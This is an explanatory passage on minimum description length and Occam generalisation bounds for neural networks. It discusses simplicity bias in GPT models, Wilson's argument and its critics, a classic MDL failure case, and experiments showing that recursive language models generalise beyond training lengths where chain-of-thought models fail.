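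One experiment used number sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions in the position i, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3 models gave a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest expression for it got longer. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. These models had been trained on human text, so they could have learned the preference from that data.

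GPT-2 models with random weights, which can't have learned anything, also produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones. A sequence of ten symbols counted as simple if it repeated a short pattern. Repetition is only one kind of regularity, but it is simple in almost any description language that people would choose. The result agrees with what Mingard and colleagues found for small classifiers.

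The choice of datasets may account for part of the match. People publish a benchmark when they expect its labels to be predictable, so a collection of benchmarks is weak evidence of how common predictable problems are.

### What the two sides disagree about

Wilson uses this evidence to argue that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. One example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted with a penalty that doubles with each power. It fits smooth data with a smooth curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly, much as large networks do. A model can therefore be flexible enough to memorise and still generalise, provided it is biased towards some solutions.

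Another of Wilson's examples shows how much the result depends on the preference built into the prior. A well-known textbook by Bishop compares polynomials by how probable each makes the training data, and concludes that an intermediate degree is best. Wilson attributes this to a bad prior, which treats the coefficients of high and low powers alike. With a prior under which high-power coefficients are probably small, the same comparison on the same data could favour polynomials of arbitrarily high degree.

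Wilson and the critics agree that the bound holds for any prior and that a badly chosen prior makes it loose. Wilson regards the match between data, networks and short programs as an established fact that completes the explanation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think the match itself still needs explaining.

### Evidence or restatement

A short measured code length might provide no new evidence if researchers had designed the code around networks they already knew to generalise. We can estimate the size of this effect by counting the bits needed to specify a choice made after seeing the data. Choosing one code from a list of 100 million takes 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image network whose program fits in 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at 8 bits per character. With 50,000 examples, adding those bits to a 10,000-bit description raises the limit on the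 generalisation gap from 26.3 to 29.1 percentage points, if we take the software library that runs the program as given. These additions are far too small to explain a saving of more than 95,000 bits.

The measurement could also have come out differently, since the same methods produced no useful short description for networks trained on random labels. They used only the training data and the weights, so a short quantised description is evidence about performance on new data. A prequential code is closer to a restatement of that performance, because computing it involves testing the network on new labels.

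Wilson cites an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but this bound has the same weakness because it relies on a prior trained on part of the data. With a prior chosen without training data, the bound is 58.2%. Random guessing has an error rate of 90%, so description length accounts for a substantial part of the network's success, but far from all of it.

Even a tight bound wouldn't show that compressibility caused the success, because a network with a longer description might have done just as well.

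### Why training finds short descriptions

A complete explanation must also show that an accurate model with a short description exists and that training finds one. The theorem proves neither, and ordinary training doesn't optimise for short descriptions.

Wilson's main suggestion is that, in a large network, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise may occupy a vastly larger volume of weight space than those that fit but don't generalise, so an optimiser would need to be adversarial to find a bad one. In support, Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues used no gradients and instead drew random weights until a network reached a low training loss. That network generalised competitively with networks trained in the usual way. Like the earlier results on full-batch training, this suggests that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent isn't necessary for good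 generalisation.

Under a prior that draws weights at random, a function with a large volume has a short description. Wilson's suggestion would therefore explain why trained networks are compressible in one sense. It would not explain why such functions match the labels of real photographs, which still depends on the data.

The effect of model size is also unsettled. Wilson states that larger models have a stronger preference for compressible solutions, and calls the reason an open question. One possible reason is that larger models have more flat regions, in which many weights can vary freely. But measurements conflict on whether larger models have shorter descriptions. Quantised descriptions usually got longer with size, while requential codes at a fixed loss got shorter.

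### When the shortest total description is a bad choice

Choosing models by description length can also fail. Grünwald and Langford (2007) proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that MDL and Bayesian methods can keep choosing a poor classifier however much data they have, even though a better one is available.

As a simplified illustration, suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 3,000 easy and 7,000 hard, each with one of two possible labels. One classifier, G, has a very short codeword. It gets every easy example right and 2,000 of the hard ones wrong, so its error rate is 20%. There is also an infinite list of other classifiers, each of which gets the easy examples right and guesses at random on the hard ones, so its expected error rate is 35%.

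With so many guessers, one will match all 7,000 hard labels by luck. The first to do so is likely to be near position 2^7,000 in the list, so naming it takes about 7,030 bits. It makes no training errors, so the sender needs no further bits to correct it. With G, the sender needs about 7,220 bits to identify the 2,000 errors. MDL therefore selects the lucky guesser, whose expected error is 35%. More data doesn't help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples.

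MDL makes this mistake because the original set of probability models was wrong. The code for the errors treats every example as equally likely to be wrong, but all of G's errors are on hard examples. A code that used this fact would need only about 6,040 bits for G's errors, and MDL would choose G.

Choosing the model with the lowest Occam bound gives the right answer here, G, without any such correction. With δ = 0.01 and a one-bit codeword for G, the bound on expected error is 21.6% for G and about 49% for the lucky guesser. Grünwald and Langford's result therefore shows a risk of minimising the total description length, not a flaw in the bounds.

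### Data from another distribution

When new examples come from a different distribution, the bounds no longer apply, and a preference for short descriptions can make generalisation worse, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* shows. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data are all strings of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits the data perfectly and may be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts. If it is, a learner that picks the shortest rule will wrongly reject 000111.

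The paper studies this problem in two kinds of language model. A chain-of-thought model writes out its working and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and passes back only the answer. The chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with a description that is longer by at most a constant factor, plus a fixed number of bits. The Occam bound on the training distribution is therefore nearly as good for the chain-of-thought model as for the recursive one.

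Outside that distribution, the extra text can mislead the model. Suppose a chain-of-thought learner finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that reads only the current subproblem. The paper proves that this rule must then give a wrong answer on some subproblem from the training data when the surrounding text is removed. Otherwise, applying the same rule to the subproblem alone would fit the training data with a rule that is just as short, which contradicts the assumption.

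The experiments used small transformers that evaluated arithmetic expressions and gave the last digit of the result. The training examples had up to 595 tokens of working. These are the accuracies on new expressions:

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
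| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| Over 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

In another test, the experimenters planted the copying shortcut described earlier, a number in the working that always equalled the answer in training. The chain-of-thought model scored 100% on new examples where the number still matched the answer. When the number no longer matched, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the misleading number 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which couldn't see the number, scored 87.3%.

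The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because they learned by gradient descent rather than by searching for the shortest rule, but their errors still follow the pattern it describes. Hiding the surrounding text works like a change of code, because rules that depend on that text no longer have a codeword. The need for this change can't be seen from the training data, which the shortcut and the intended rule fit equally well.
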